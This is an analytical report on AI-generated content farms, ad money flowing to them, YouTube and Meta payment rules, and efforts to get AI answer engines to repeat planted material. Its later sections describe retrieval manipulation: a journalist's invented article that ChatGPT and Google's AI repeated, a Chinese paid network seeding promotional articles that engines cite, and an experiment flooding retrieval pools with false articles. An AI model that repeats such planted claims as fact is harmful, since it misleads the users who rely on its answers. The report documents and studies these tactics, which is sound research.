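NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, keeps a list of news and information sites that AI appears to write. It found 49 in the spring of 2023 and had 125 about two weeks later, according to MediaPost's *AI-Generated News Sites More Than Double*. The list soon reached 150 and later grew to almost 1,000. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, put it at 3,006 on March 17, 2026.

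To get onto NewsGuard's earlier lists, a site had to publish a substantial amount of AI content without adequate human oversight, hide that it did so, and look to an ordinary reader like news written by people, according to The Decoder's *NewsGuard identifies nearly 1000 unreliable AI bot websites in 16 languages*. These criteria are close to the definition of a content agent, though NewsGuard could only infer the lack of oversight from the pages.

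The count reflects how NewsGuard searches more than how many such sites exist. According to The Decoder, the number of sites doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 a month by March 2026. Doubling from 1,500 to 3,000 averages only 125 a month, so growth had sped up sharply. More new sites may have been appearing, but NewsGuard (2026) had also just started using Pangram's detector to find them. The list is certainly incomplete. He and Govindan's archive sample alone contained about 8,500 machine-written sites, and TAG counted 11,552 domains with AI slop, although neither study covered only sites that look like news.

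Large companies help pay for these sites, mostly without knowing it. Playwire's *AI Content Farms Are Growing Fast* (2026) repeats NewsGuard's finding that ads from 141 major brands appeared on them. NewsGuard recorded 393 of these ads on 55 sites in May and June 2023. Google had served 356 of them, or 91%.

This proves that Google's network was paying such sites, but it is weaker evidence that Google was laxer than its rivals. Google is the largest supplier of ads on the web, so it would serve most of the ads on almost any group of small sites. A fair comparison would need Google's share of ads on ordinary sites of the same size. The analysts also recorded only the ads they happened to see. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells advertisers a list of sites to avoid.

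### Google's enforcement figures

Google publishes yearly totals for its action against publishers. Its *2025 Ads Safety Report* says the company blocked or restricted ads on more than 480 million web pages and took action against more than 245,000 publisher sites. The previous year's figures were 1.3 billion pages and 220,000 sites, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Suspended 200% More Advertisers (39.2M) & Removed 5.5 Billion Ads* (2025). The number of pages fell by 63% while the number of sites rose by 11%, and Google does not explain the difference.

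Google breaks down the page total by type of violation. Sexual content accounts for 409 million pages, or 85%. The other categories are dangerous or derogatory content, shocking content, weapons, gambling, alcohol, tobacco, sexually explicit content and malware. The breakdown has no category for copied, low-value or mass-produced pages, or for pages with more ads than content, although Google's policies prohibit ads on all of these.

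The missing categories could be too small to list, since the nine published categories add up to about 481 million pages, nearly the whole total. Google may instead deal with low-value publishers one site at a time. They would then be among the 245,000 sites it acted against, but Google gives no reasons for those actions. It also doesn't report how many applicants it rejected, how much income it withheld or how many sites use its ads. Without that last number, nobody can work out what share of publishers it punishes.

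Google says better software cut incorrect suspensions of advertiser accounts by 80%, but it gives no equivalent figure for publishers. A blogger who loses AdSense by mistake can appeal, but can't tell from the report how often such mistakes happen.

### Who has a reason to look away

An ad network's cut from a bad site can be far larger than the cost of checking it. The example site earns $500 a month. If Google's buying platform supplied all its ads, advertisers paid about $735 a month and Google kept $235 of that. Checking 15 of the site's pages at Pangram's price would cost $8.25.

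But Google wouldn't necessarily lose the $235. When one site disappears, an advertiser with a fixed budget still spends the money. Its software bids for space on another site, where Google may well take a similar cut. The temptation is stronger for a small exchange, which could lose the sale to a competitor. TAG found AI slop rates of 4% to 8% on smaller exchanges and those that sell ads styled like articles, and advised buyers to examine them more closely. But it gave only "single-digit rates" for large exchanges, so the gap may be small.

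Google's position is unusual because it also owns a leading exchange and the ad server that many publishers use to choose between exchanges. Rijo (2026), in *Unsealed ruling orders Google to open AdX and DFP to Prebid*, reports that a court has ordered Google to connect both to Prebid, a shared auction system that Google does not control. Google must also share data on bids and accept a technical monitor for six years. These remedies are meant to help rival exchanges compete, but they may also weaken Google's power over publishers, including its ability to punish those that break its policies, because a site that loses Google's ads will find it easier to sell ad space through another exchange.

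The verification companies have a clearer conflict of interest. Ebiquity, a consultancy that audits advertising, points out in *Row over MFA label for publishers hits boiling point* that they generally charge by the number of ads they check. A budget buys more ads on made-for-advertising sites, so it generates more fees. At the relative prices implied by the 2023 study, an advertiser who moved a dollar to other sites would buy about a third fewer ads, cutting the verification company's fees from that dollar by the same proportion. Ebiquity says these companies made millions while classifying such sites as visible, free of fraud and safe for brands.

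Advertisers provide some check on these sites without anyone having to pass a law or win a lawsuit, because they fund the system and don't want to pay for junk. After the ANA study, agencies started to exclude made-for-advertising sites, and verification companies began selling tools to avoid them. Integral Ad Science, another verification company, released a filter for low-quality AI content in May 2026, so it can now earn money from keeping ads off such pages.

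Pressure from advertisers depends on what they measure, however, and automated sites do well on the usual measurements. In TAG's study, AI slop had less bot traffic than clean sites (0.05% of ads compared with 0.32%), and more of its ads were visible on screen (77.2% compared with 74.9%). It was graded as premium more than 70% of the time. Advertisers paid $7.08 per 1,000 ads that met the quality tests on AI slop sites, 15% more than on clean sites. PPC Land's explanation is that the owners build pages to load quickly and pass these checks. None of the checks measures whether a person wrote the content, so advertisers who rely on them will see no reason to complain.

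Advertisers' filters also exclude publishers they aren't meant to exclude. According to the ANA, outdated keyword filters can keep ads off 30% to 50% of the space on professional news sites because reports on wars and crimes contain words the filters block. Some news publishers have also been labeled made-for-advertising. They argue that their journalism sets them apart, but under the agreed definition, the consultancy Ebiquity is right to argue that a page that is 60% ads and buys 90% of its visitors deserves the label however good the article is.

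Advertisers could avoid most of the problem by buying only from lists of approved sites, as the ANA recommends. The ANA counted about 4,500 made-for-advertising sites in 2023, too many to block individually when new ones cost so little to set up. In the third quarter of 2025, none of the spending on the 100 largest sites and apps in its data went to made-for-advertising sites, compared with 5.6% of spending outside the largest 3,000. But the other 94.4% of that spending went to small publishers that were not listed as made-for-advertising sites, and an advertiser who buys only from the largest sites stops paying those publishers too.

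## YouTube and Facebook rules on paying for mass-produced content

A website that loses its AdSense account can apply to another ad network, and a site that Google demotes can buy traffic elsewhere. A YouTube channel has fewer alternatives, because YouTube hosts the videos, recommends them, sells the ads and pays the creator. Meta, which owns Facebook, has much the same control over pages there. Either company can stop paying for mass-produced content, stop recommending it or delete it. The choice matters because a channel that earns nothing from YouTube may still reach millions of people there.

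### How YouTube pays creators

YouTube shares income with more than 3 million creators through its Partner Program. It pays creators 55% of the net revenue from ads shown with their ordinary videos. Ads between Shorts, the brief videos that viewers swipe through, aren't tied to any one video, so YouTube divides that money according to views and pays creators 45% of their allocation. It also shares some of its subscription income.

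To earn from ads, a new YouTube channel needs 1,000 subscribers and either 4,000 hours of viewing in a year or 10 million Shorts views, according to PetaPixel's *YouTube Is Making It Harder for New Creators to Get Paid* (2026). From February 1, 2027, new applicants will need twice as many hours or Shorts views. Channels already in the revenue-sharing program can stay, but they will earn a share of Shorts revenue only while they have at least 10 million Shorts views over the previous 90 days.

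The second change could hurt owners who spread their output over many channels. Suppose 1,000 Shorts views pay five cents. An owner with 20 channels, each with 5 million views in 90 days, now earns $5,000 in that time. Under the new rule, the owner will earn nothing from those views, while a single channel with all 100 million will still earn $5,000. A person with one small channel will also lose income. YouTube presents the change as a reward for creators who "drive conversation and engagement", so any effect on spam may be incidental.

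### What the 2025 change did

On July 15, 2025, YouTube renamed its "repetitious content" rule "inauthentic content" and made it clearer that the rule covered mass-produced videos. It said it had never allowed such content to earn money. Digiday reported in *YouTube's AI slop crackdown has creators concerned, marketers cheering* that some creators were worried and marketers were pleased, but a YouTube spokeswoman called the change a "minor update", and PPC Land reported that enforcement standards stayed the same. AdTech Today quoted YouTube in *YouTube Updates Monetization Policy to Address Inauthentic Content* as saying that channels using AI "remain eligible for monetization".

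Under the 2025 rule, whether YouTube paid a channel depended mainly on how much its videos varied. A channel could reuse the same introduction if the average viewer could clearly tell that the rest of each video was different. YouTube would not pay for slideshows with little commentary, readings of other people's articles, or AI videos made from generic templates without the creator's own "insights or perspective".

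A content agent that made a different documentary every day might therefore have met the written rule even if nobody watched the films before publication, while a person who made hundreds of nearly identical quizzes by hand would have broken it. Kapwing's *AI Slop Report* quotes YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, as saying of AI content, "What's important is that it was done by a human being." His remark suggests a stricter standard than the written rule, which did not require a person to check each video.

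YouTube applies the rule to whole channels. Its reviewers can't watch everything, so they may focus on a channel's main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, and those that account for most of its viewing time. If they find a violation, YouTube can stop all payments to the channel and withhold earnings connected with the violation. An investigation can delay payment by up to 90 days. Owners who open another channel to get around the penalty risk losing all their channels.

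These powers could make removal a better deterrent than it is for websites. If YouTube kept the last three months' income, an owner whose set-up costs equalled one month's income would lose money on average once the monthly chance of removal exceeded 32%. The threshold was 50% for the website that forfeited one month's pay.

### The rules in 2026

YouTube rewrote its guidance again in July 2026. Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can't monetize "generic or repetitive content"* (2026) lists three kinds of content that YouTube will not pay for:

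- generic or repetitive content, including AI videos that look mass-produced
- "unsatisfying or off-putting" content, such as a series about animals in distress or unrelated AI clips joined together to shock viewers
- AI characters who pose as human experts and give advice on subjects such as health, law, finance or politics

YouTube again said the rules hadn't changed. A spokesperson told Tubefilter that the new wording would give creators "more actionable feedback", and Matt Halprin, YouTube's trust and safety chief, denied announcing a new policy, according to Net Influencer's *YouTube's Trust & Safety Chief Details Three Categories of Content*. *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid* (Southern, 2026) also describes the change as a clarification.

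That is a little hard to reconcile with the text, because a channel whose AI doctor gave different advice in every video would have passed the 2025 test of variety as written. Reviewers may already have been refusing to pay such channels under a broader reading of "inauthentic", but creators could not have learned that from the published examples.

In December 2026, YouTube announced a music rule that depends much more directly on how a track is made. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*, YouTube is excluding "fully AI" tracks from subscription payouts so that more of the money goes to human artists. An original and carefully chosen track can lose this income even if it resembles nothing else on the channel. Hutchinson expects questions about which tracks count as fully AI. A song with human lyrics and a generated voice, for example, may not.

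### Kapwing's survey of AI-made channels

Kapwing, a video-editing software company, published the best-known estimate of how much AI slop YouTube carries. Its researchers went through the 100 top trending channels in each country in October 2025 and identified the AI slop channels by hand. They classed 278 of 15,000 channels as slop, according to The Daily Dot. Together, the 278 had 221 million subscribers and more than 63 billion views.

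The researchers also opened a new YouTube account and recorded the first 500 Shorts it showed them. AI had generated 104 (21%) of these. The researchers classed 165 (33%) as "brainrot", meaning nonsensical, compulsive video that is often AI-generated. The two groups can overlap.

One new account is a small basis for claims about YouTube as a whole. The account had no viewing history, and the videos shown early on may have affected later recommendations. The 21% also includes every AI-generated video, regardless of quality. It is still useful evidence of what YouTube may recommend to someone with no viewing history. Its recommendation system determines that selection, whatever mix of videos people upload.

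Kapwing's earnings figures are much less reliable. It took them from Social Blade, a website that estimates a range of income from public view counts, and used the midpoint of each range. According to The Decoder, the 278 channels earned an estimated $117 million a year, and the top ten $33.6 million. Kapwing estimated that the most viewed channel, *Bandar Apna Dost*, an Indian series about a realistic monkey, earned $4.25 million a year.

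That channel had 2.07 billion views, so the estimate is about $2 per 1,000 views. The rate for the second most viewed channel is almost exactly the same, which suggests that the estimates barely account for differences between channels. Shorts generally pay far less per view than long videos. If all of the first channel's views came from Shorts, they would have earned about $104,000 in total at the five cents per 1,000 assumed above. Kapwing also didn't know whether the channels belonged to the Partner Program.

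Even much smaller sums could attract producers. The Decoder cites the journalist Max Read, who observed that most slop producers live in middle-income countries, such as India, Kenya and Vietnam, where a channel could earn more than the typical wage.

### What happened to the largest channels

Several of the channels in Kapwing's survey disappeared within months. The removals began in late 2025 and sped up in January 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Is YouTube Finally Cracking Down on AI?*, around the time Mohan named AI slop as a priority for the year. Net Influencer reported that Kapwing found 16 channels gone: 11 no longer existed, and five had no videos left. Tubefilter's *YouTube has banned some slop channels* (2026) put the number at 18 or more.

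The two most subscribed channels in the survey, each with nearly 6 million subscribers, were among them. *Cuentos Facinantes* [sic] showed crude videos based on the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball*, and *Imperio de Jesus* ran quizzes in which Jesus had to beat Satan or the Grinch.

OutlierKit, a company that sells tools to YouTube creators, gives combined figures for the 16 channels. If all of them were in Kapwing's original survey, they made up only a small part of it:

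| | AI slop channels in the survey | Channels gone by early 2026 | Share gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | 278 | 16 | 6% |
| Subscribers | 221 million | 35 million | 16% |
| Views | 63 billion | 4.7 billion | 7% |
| Estimated yearly earnings | $117 million | $9.8 million | 8% |

YouTube seems to have targeted channels with many subscribers, but three of the five with the most subscribers survived this round. It may also have stopped paying some of the remaining channels, though outsiders would have difficulty telling.

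According to OutlierKit, YouTube said it removed the channels for breaking its policies on spam and deceptive practices. The best-known action against AI slop on YouTube therefore did not use the payment rule, which carries a weaker penalty designed for mass-produced videos.

### Facebook's bonuses

Facebook's payments gave people a reason to flood the site with AI images. In 2024, 404 Media reported that people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines were making strange AI pictures for Facebook because Meta's bonus programme paid them for posts that drew enough reactions, comments and other engagement. Online tutorials taught others to do the same.

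Such a scheme rewards quantity when each attempt costs almost nothing. Suppose an owner posts 1,500 images a month at a cent each, and one in 500 becomes popular enough to earn $50. The batch costs $15, and the three popular images bring in $150. If each image took a dollar's worth of human work, the batch would cost $1,500 and the owner would give up. Facebook's recommendations make this possible because they can show an image to people who have never heard of the page.

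In July 2025, Meta announced penalties for accounts that repeatedly reused other people's videos, photos or text without meaningful changes. These accounts would temporarily lose access to Facebook's payment programmes, and Facebook would show all their posts to fewer people. Meta said it had acted against about 500,000 accounts for spam or fake engagement in the first half of 2025 and had removed about 10 million profiles that impersonated large content producers.

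We can learn little about AI pages from either figure. The 500,000 includes accounts that received milder penalties, such as having their comments made less prominent, and Meta did not count mass-produced AI content separately. A rule against copying also does not cover the pictures in the example above, because an AI image of a shrimp-shaped cathedral may be worthless without being a copy of anyone else's post.

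*Truth, a casualty in Meta's content monetization program* (Docot, 2026) says that Meta still pays for views and engagement while AI-generated disinformation spreads, and that corrections arrive after the money has been earned. Euronews' *Banned but still paid* (2026) describes disinformation accounts that kept making money on Facebook despite bans. Banning an account does not stop the payments if the same people can collect them through another one.

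On December 2, 2026, Meta changed its recommendation rules for realistic AI content. EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026) reports that Meta now requires labels on images as well as video and audio, and that unlabeled content may no longer qualify for recommendation on Facebook or Instagram. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Dupré, 2026) adds that Meta will notify creators, who can add a label or ask for a review. Accounts that repeatedly break the rule face a wider loss of recommendations.

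This penalty is mild for a first offence. An owner can wait until Meta notices, then add the label and regain the post's eligibility, losing only some views. Meta also exempts obviously unreal content, such as cartoons about quarrelling fruit. A page that labels its realistic videos can publish hundreds a day without breaking this rule, though some of Meta's other rules may apply. The rule should make deception harder, which is worthwhile, but it isn't aimed at mass production.

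### Rules on other platforms

Most social platforms govern AI content by applying their existing rules. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected 2,518 web pages from 40 popular platforms between April and June 2025. Of the 27 platforms that explained how they governed AI content, 25 applied existing rules on matters such as impersonation, fraud and copyright. Eighteen had measures for disclosing or labelling AI content, and only five restricted AI content that broke no other rule.

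Six platforms limited payment for AI content: DeviantArt, Medium, Patreon, Pixiv, Reddit and SoundCloud. Most are communities for creative work, where members may object to competing with machines for money. YouTube and Facebook were not among the six, but the researchers looked for passages that mentioned AI, so a general rule against paying for repetitive videos would not have counted. The data also predate YouTube's July 2025 revision. One of the study's nine authors works at Google, which owns YouTube.

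Medium, a site for essays and articles, had one of the strictest approaches. It barred AI-generated writing from earning money through its Partner Program and kept fully AI-generated articles out of its wider recommendations. Software flagged suspected articles and people reviewed the results. A writer expelled from the programme for putting AI text behind the paywall could not appeal. Gao and colleagues found no platform that described a way to appeal penalties under its rules on paying for AI content. Because they studied published rules, they can't say how often Medium caught anyone or made a mistake.

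### When the payments stop and the audience stays

A payment rule may do little to discourage mass-produced videos if a recommendation system keeps bringing them viewers. Channel owners can earn money in other ways. One of the most viewed channels in Kapwing's survey, South Korea's *Three Minutes Wisdom*, had what appeared to be an affiliate link to a large online shop. *Bandar Apna Dost* also posted its monkey videos on Facebook and had about 100,000 followers on Instagram. An owner who wants to spread propaganda may not need income from the videos.

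DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) provides some support for this argument. It describes a coordinated network that used artificial newsreaders, invented headlines and scripts written by language models to cover the war in Ukraine. One video, from January 2026, claimed that Russia had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv. The network was still publishing months after YouTube revised its payment rule. But the view count doesn't show whether YouTube was paying the channels. If it was, the channels are evidence of poor enforcement, and a properly enforced payment rule might still have worked.

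Hutchinson notes that YouTube also stopped paying various channels that published fake, AI-generated film trailers, a step Deadline reported in May 2025. Cutting off payments evidently did not get rid of the genre. OECD's *YouTube Shuts Down AI-Generated Fake Movie Trailer Channels* (2025) reports that in December YouTube terminated two prominent trailer channels, which had more than 2 million subscribers and a billion views.

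Payment rules can still be useful despite this argument. Someone who makes monkey videos only for a share of YouTube's ad revenue has no reason to continue once that share is gone, however many people watch. The rules should work best on owners with no other income, who may well be the majority of small operators. Nobody outside the companies has the data to check, because a channel's public page doesn't show whether it belongs to the Partner Program.

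YouTube's financial interest in keeping these channels looks fairly weak. If creators did receive $117 million a year as 55% of ad revenue, YouTube kept about $96 million, a tiny part of its tens of billions in ad revenue. Many viewers would also watch something else if the slop disappeared. A more serious difficulty is that YouTube encourages people to make videos with AI. More than a million channels a day used its AI creation tools in December 2025, according to Android Central's *YouTube will help creators use AI in 2026*. YouTube can hardly treat AI use as evidence of spam, so it has to judge quality.

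YouTube says it welcomes AI as a creative tool and acts against poor or deceptive uses of it. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has been testing surveys that ask viewers about AI slop. Surveys could reveal dissatisfaction that viewing figures miss, since people sometimes watch a video to the end and regret it. Meta lets people publish realistic AI content if they label it, and limits recommendations of it if they don't.

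Both companies have also penalized the wrong people, according to their users. Constantin reports that human creators who never appear on screen said they lost out in YouTube's crackdown. Their narrated slideshows and stock footage can look like the work of a content agent. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's software deleted Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that software often handled the appeals too. Tougher limits on recommendations would make such errors more harmful. A creator who wrongly loses YouTube's payments still has an audience and can look for a sponsor while appealing, but one who also loses the audience has little to offer a sponsor.

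## Content written to be repeated by AI answers

YouTube or an ad network can discourage mass-produced content by refusing to pay for it, but this has no effect on a company that publishes articles to get ChatGPT to recommend its liver tablets. The company earns its money from the tablets, so the articles need no ads and hardly any readers, as long as AI answers repeat what they say. Marketers call this practice generative engine optimisation, and agencies sell it as a service.

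### Fewer clicks, more valuable mentions

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11,500 Google searches run in December 2025. Google showed an AI Overview for 51.5% of the 5,000 searches that best represented ordinary use. The rate was 94.6% for complex questions taken from Reddit and 17.4% for shopping keywords.

Many users don't click on anything after reading an AI answer. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) cites two estimates of the lost traffic. Agarwal and Sen found in a field experiment that AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimated that AI Overviews reduced Wikipedia page views by about 15%.

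If the example site from earlier lost 38% of its visitors, its income would fall from $500 to $310 a month. It would still earn back its $422 set-up cost in about six weeks. A site of the same size that had paid $10 a page for human writing would need 27 years to earn back that cost, instead of 17. AI answers could therefore drive out paid writers before they drive out content agents.

A mention in an AI answer can be worth far more to a seller than the ad revenue from a visit. Suppose 1,000 people read an answer that recommends a mattress, five of them buy it, and the maker earns $200 on each. That comes to $1,000, while 1,000 visits to the example site bring in $5 from ads. These numbers are invented, but they show why a seller might pay for articles that would never earn their cost from advertising.

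The effect of AI answers on what people write is less clear. Zhang and colleagues studied it by tracking 105,012 discussion communities on Reddit from January 2024 to July 2025. Google bars communities marked "not safe for work" from AI Overviews but includes them in ordinary results, so the researchers used them as a comparison group. After Google extended AI Overviews to six more countries on August 15, 2024, daily comments in the general-audience communities rose by 12.0% relative to the comparison group, but there was no clear effect on new posts.

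Comments increased 2.3 times as much in communities that share opinions and experiences as in factual ones. A summary can answer a factual question, but a summary of a discussion may make people want to read the rest. The extra gain for experience-based communities disappeared after Google introduced AI Mode, which lets users ask follow-up questions.

One weakness of the estimate is that Americans had had AI Overviews since May 2024, so the feature was already available during part of the "before" period. Anything else that affected the two groups differently would also distort the result. The contrast between facts and experience is probably the most relevant finding for automated publishers, because a summary can replace most of what a generated page on how long boiled eggs keep offers.

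### How a page gets into an answer

According to its guide for website owners, Google writes AI answers using pages retrieved from its ordinary search index. The model also runs related searches of its own. If someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, it might search for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals".

A page can therefore get into an answer without ranking well for the user's question. Ranking for one of the narrower searches, which probably have less competition, may be enough. Grossman and colleagues found that, of the pages listed in either the AI Overview or the first page of results, on average only 18% appeared in both. Each listed about nine pages, so roughly six of the nine sources in a typical AI Overview were not on the first page. A page in ninth place gets few clicks in ordinary results, but the model can still take a sentence from it.

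In February 2026, BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed how easy it can be to get AI answers to repeat a false claim. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he said he had published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which gets little traffic, and cited an invented contest in South Dakota. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating his claim to be a champion. The article did not fool Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, according to Germain's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*.

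This was an easy test because the search presumably had no other articles on the subject to retrieve, whereas an article about liver tablets has to compete with thousands of others.

### A paid network on Chinese platforms

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHUNTER*, mapped a commercial network that places such articles for clients. They began by ordering two articles about a fictitious company from a Chinese vendor, which led them to two accounts that certainly published for money. From there they repeated the same steps:

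1. A language model read the titles of an account's other articles and picked out the names of likely clients.
2. The researchers searched the platforms for those names and noted which other accounts had used them in titles.
3. They accepted an account if it had published since the start of 2025 and showed a sign of coordination, such as promoting several clients, sharing titles with another account, or posting about a client within a day of at least two others.
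4. They collected the titles of the accepted accounts and started again.

They found 3,755 accounts: 2,397 on Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles; 1,067 on Baijiahao, a publishing platform owned by the search company Baidu; and 291 on 360kuai, which belongs to Baidu's rival Qihoo 360. They analysed 1,985 of these accounts and counted 466,357 promotional articles.

Both totals are uncertain. Only 11% of the articles name an identified client in the title, and the researchers classified the rest from the titles' wording and the accounts' history. In a sample of 72 accounts, a human checker agreed with 60 of the 65 the method had accepted. But the sample contained only seven ordinary accounts, and the method wrongly accepted five of them. On the other hand, the search missed any account that never used a known client's name in a title.

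The accounts pose as news outlets or experts, but the median one on Bilibili had nine followers. They mostly promote ordinary goods and services, such as skincare, cat food and exam courses. In the main group of Bilibili accounts, rankings and buying advice grew from 16% of promotional articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025. One campaign for a bicycle brand used 188 accounts and 1,185 articles. Tang and colleagues don't establish how many articles a language model wrote, but the accounts share title templates, which suggests mass production.

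In October 2026, the researchers asked nine answer engines nine buying questions and checked the pages the engines cited. The table shows the share of those pages that they could link to the network under three definitions, each broader than the last.

| Answer engine | Written by a network account | Including likely copies | Including any page that names the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% |
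| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0% | 2% | 15% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| All nine | 4.5% | 7.2% | 20% |

The last column includes genuine press coverage, so its figures are upper limits. ChatGPT has no matches under the two narrower definitions, so the study doesn't show that ChatGPT cited the network. The researchers tested ChatGPT and Gemini through programming interfaces to older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which may choose sources differently from the current ones.

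Wenxin has the highest figures largely because it draws on its owner's platform, Baijiahao, which accounted for more than a quarter of its citations. Most of the other engines reached the network through copies of its articles on other sites.

Publishing on a large platform also protects the network from penalties aimed at whole sites. A search engine can drop a content agent's website from its index, but Baidu is very unlikely to drop Baijiahao, and Google won't remove Reddit just because some accounts advertise there. Google's site reputation policy explicitly exempts press release services and sites designed for user-generated content. Google prohibits spam that users post on other people's sites, so it can act against individual articles, but an account with nine followers is easy to replace.

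The network also seems able to change its style quickly. In March 2026, China's state broadcaster showed a vendor using ranked lists to get major assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days. The number of active accounts did not fall afterwards. But on the main Bilibili accounts, the share of promotional articles with rankings in their titles fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, and titles phrased as buyers' questions became more common. This looks like evasion, though clients may have started to ask for something else.

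### Whether the placements work

These campaigns may not get clients the AI recommendations they pay for. Tang and colleagues chose 14 clients with long campaigns and asked eight of the engines for recommendations in each client's product category. The answers named the client 52% of the time, which seems high for lesser-known brands, and a leading brand 68% of the time. However, the clients that published more were not named more often. A second test, with 40 other clients, found a correlation of almost exactly zero between the number of articles a client published and its chance of being named.

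The product category mattered much more. At least 79% of answers named the client in five categories, including exam preparation, but at most 17% did in four others, including cat food and air conditioners. The researchers could not explain the difference.

Some clients may be mentioned because they are genuinely popular. In an earlier round of questions, answers named the client 59% of the time when a page they cited named it, and 15% of the time when none did. Planted articles would produce that pattern, but so would honest reviews. Although the network had published articles defending a stock-advice firm, 19 of 25 answers about the firm mentioned that a regulator had penalised it.

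This evidence doesn't show that placements are useless. Every client in both tests had already bought some, so the first few articles might help a lot and the rest add nothing. A vendor could test this by choosing at random which new clients to promote first and querying the engines about all of them while the others wait. Even a small effect could keep clients buying. If an article costs a few dollars and the mattress maker earns $200 per sale, one extra sale pays for dozens of articles.

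### Machine-written pages among the sources

Among the pages that AI answers cite, machine-written ones are easier to count than planted ones. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their ordinary web interfaces. They collected the text of 19,154 cited pages, and Pangram's detector classed 16% of it as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. Health had the highest share of the three subjects.

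The true figures are probably higher, because the detector missed about 31% of articles in a test on 105 from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written.

The engines may just reflect what is on the web, since the 16% falls between Bestvater and colleagues' estimate for English pages and Visokay and colleagues' higher one. AI-written pages are not always bad, and some in the study were on government and United Nations sites. But *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (2026) provides some evidence of a preference for AI-written pages. On subjects such as health and money, Google's AI Overviews cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even when both had the same search rank.

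Blocking a few bad sites would do little about this. The 25 most cited sites in Allaham and Diakopoulos' study supplied only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages. Two thirds of the sites with AI-generated pages had only one.

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), who work for the South Korean search company Naver, tested what happens as the share of AI-written pages grows. They took 1,000 questions with known answers and collected ten Google results for each. A cheap language model then combined material from those results into 20 new articles per question. The researchers added the articles one at a time. After each addition, a ranking program picked the ten best pages and a model wrote an answer from them.

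When AI-written articles made up 67% of the pool, they took about 80% of the top ten places, compared with the 67% expected from random selection, so the rankers favoured them moderately. The answers stayed about as accurate as before, at 68% to 71%, partly because the generated articles contained the right answer more often than the original pages did. A company that monitored only accuracy would not notice that it was relying on fewer independent sources.

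The researchers repeated the experiment with articles that contained deliberate falsehoods. When these articles made up 67% of the pool, a standard keyword-based ranker gave them 19% of the top ten places, and a ranker that used a language model gave them less than 0.1%. Even when the keyword ranker chose the results, the model that wrote the answers cited almost none of these articles.

That is encouraging, but it may not help much against paid recommendations. Yu and colleagues' false articles gave wrong names and numbers for questions with a known answer. There is no agreed answer to which liver tablet is best, so a model is less likely to recognise a planted answer.

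### Google's clarification of May 2026

On May 15, 2026, Google extended its definition of spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google said it was only clarifying rules it already enforced, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. Publishers had some reason to be unsure whether the rules already covered AI answers, because Search Engine Roundtable had reported in January 2025 that sites under a manual action could still appear in AI Overviews.

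Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* explains that Google can now cite an explicit rule when it applies its usual penalties to a site that uses spam tactics to get itself or a brand into an AI answer.

Google (2026) announced its guide to AI answers on the same day. Under the guide, a publisher commits scaled content abuse by making a separate page for every related search that the model might run, mainly to influence the model's answers. This example fits many content agents.

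Google's spam policies cover paid recommendations less clearly. In the guide, Google says that seeking "inauthentic" mentions across the web "isn't as helpful as it might seem." The phrase appears only there, among tactics that site owners can ignore, although PPC Land (2026) treats it as a spam rule. The spam policies do prohibit paying for articles with links that raise a site's ranking. Their examples don't include articles that praise a brand without linking to it, but an AI answer can repeat a brand's name without a link. Google could still punish such articles under its general definition of spam, which covers any attempt to manipulate AI answers, but it would have to identify which mentions someone had paid for.

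There is little evidence so far that the clarification has changed anything. In the BBC's follow-up, *Google's AI is being manipulated. The search giant is quietly fighting back* (2026), Ray, the consultant who had predicted the November core update, said Google was adding more caveats to its answers and sometimes advising shoppers to read independent reviews. Google did not reply to the BBC's questions about this. Chatha, also interviewed, called the effort "whack-a-mole" and said companies were already moving from blog posts on their own sites to subtler forms of promotion.

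Five months after the clarification, Tang and colleagues still found pages from the Chinese network among the sources of Google's AI answers. They have no figures from before May, so the number of these pages may have fallen. Google's spam updates since then could also have removed planted pages, but Google has not said how many.

### Rules at other answer engines

Google's policy doesn't bind ChatGPT or Copilot, and a page that Google has removed may still turn up in their answers. However, PPC Land reports that in February 2026, both Google and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, indicated that showing AI crawlers different pages from the ones people see counts as cloaking.

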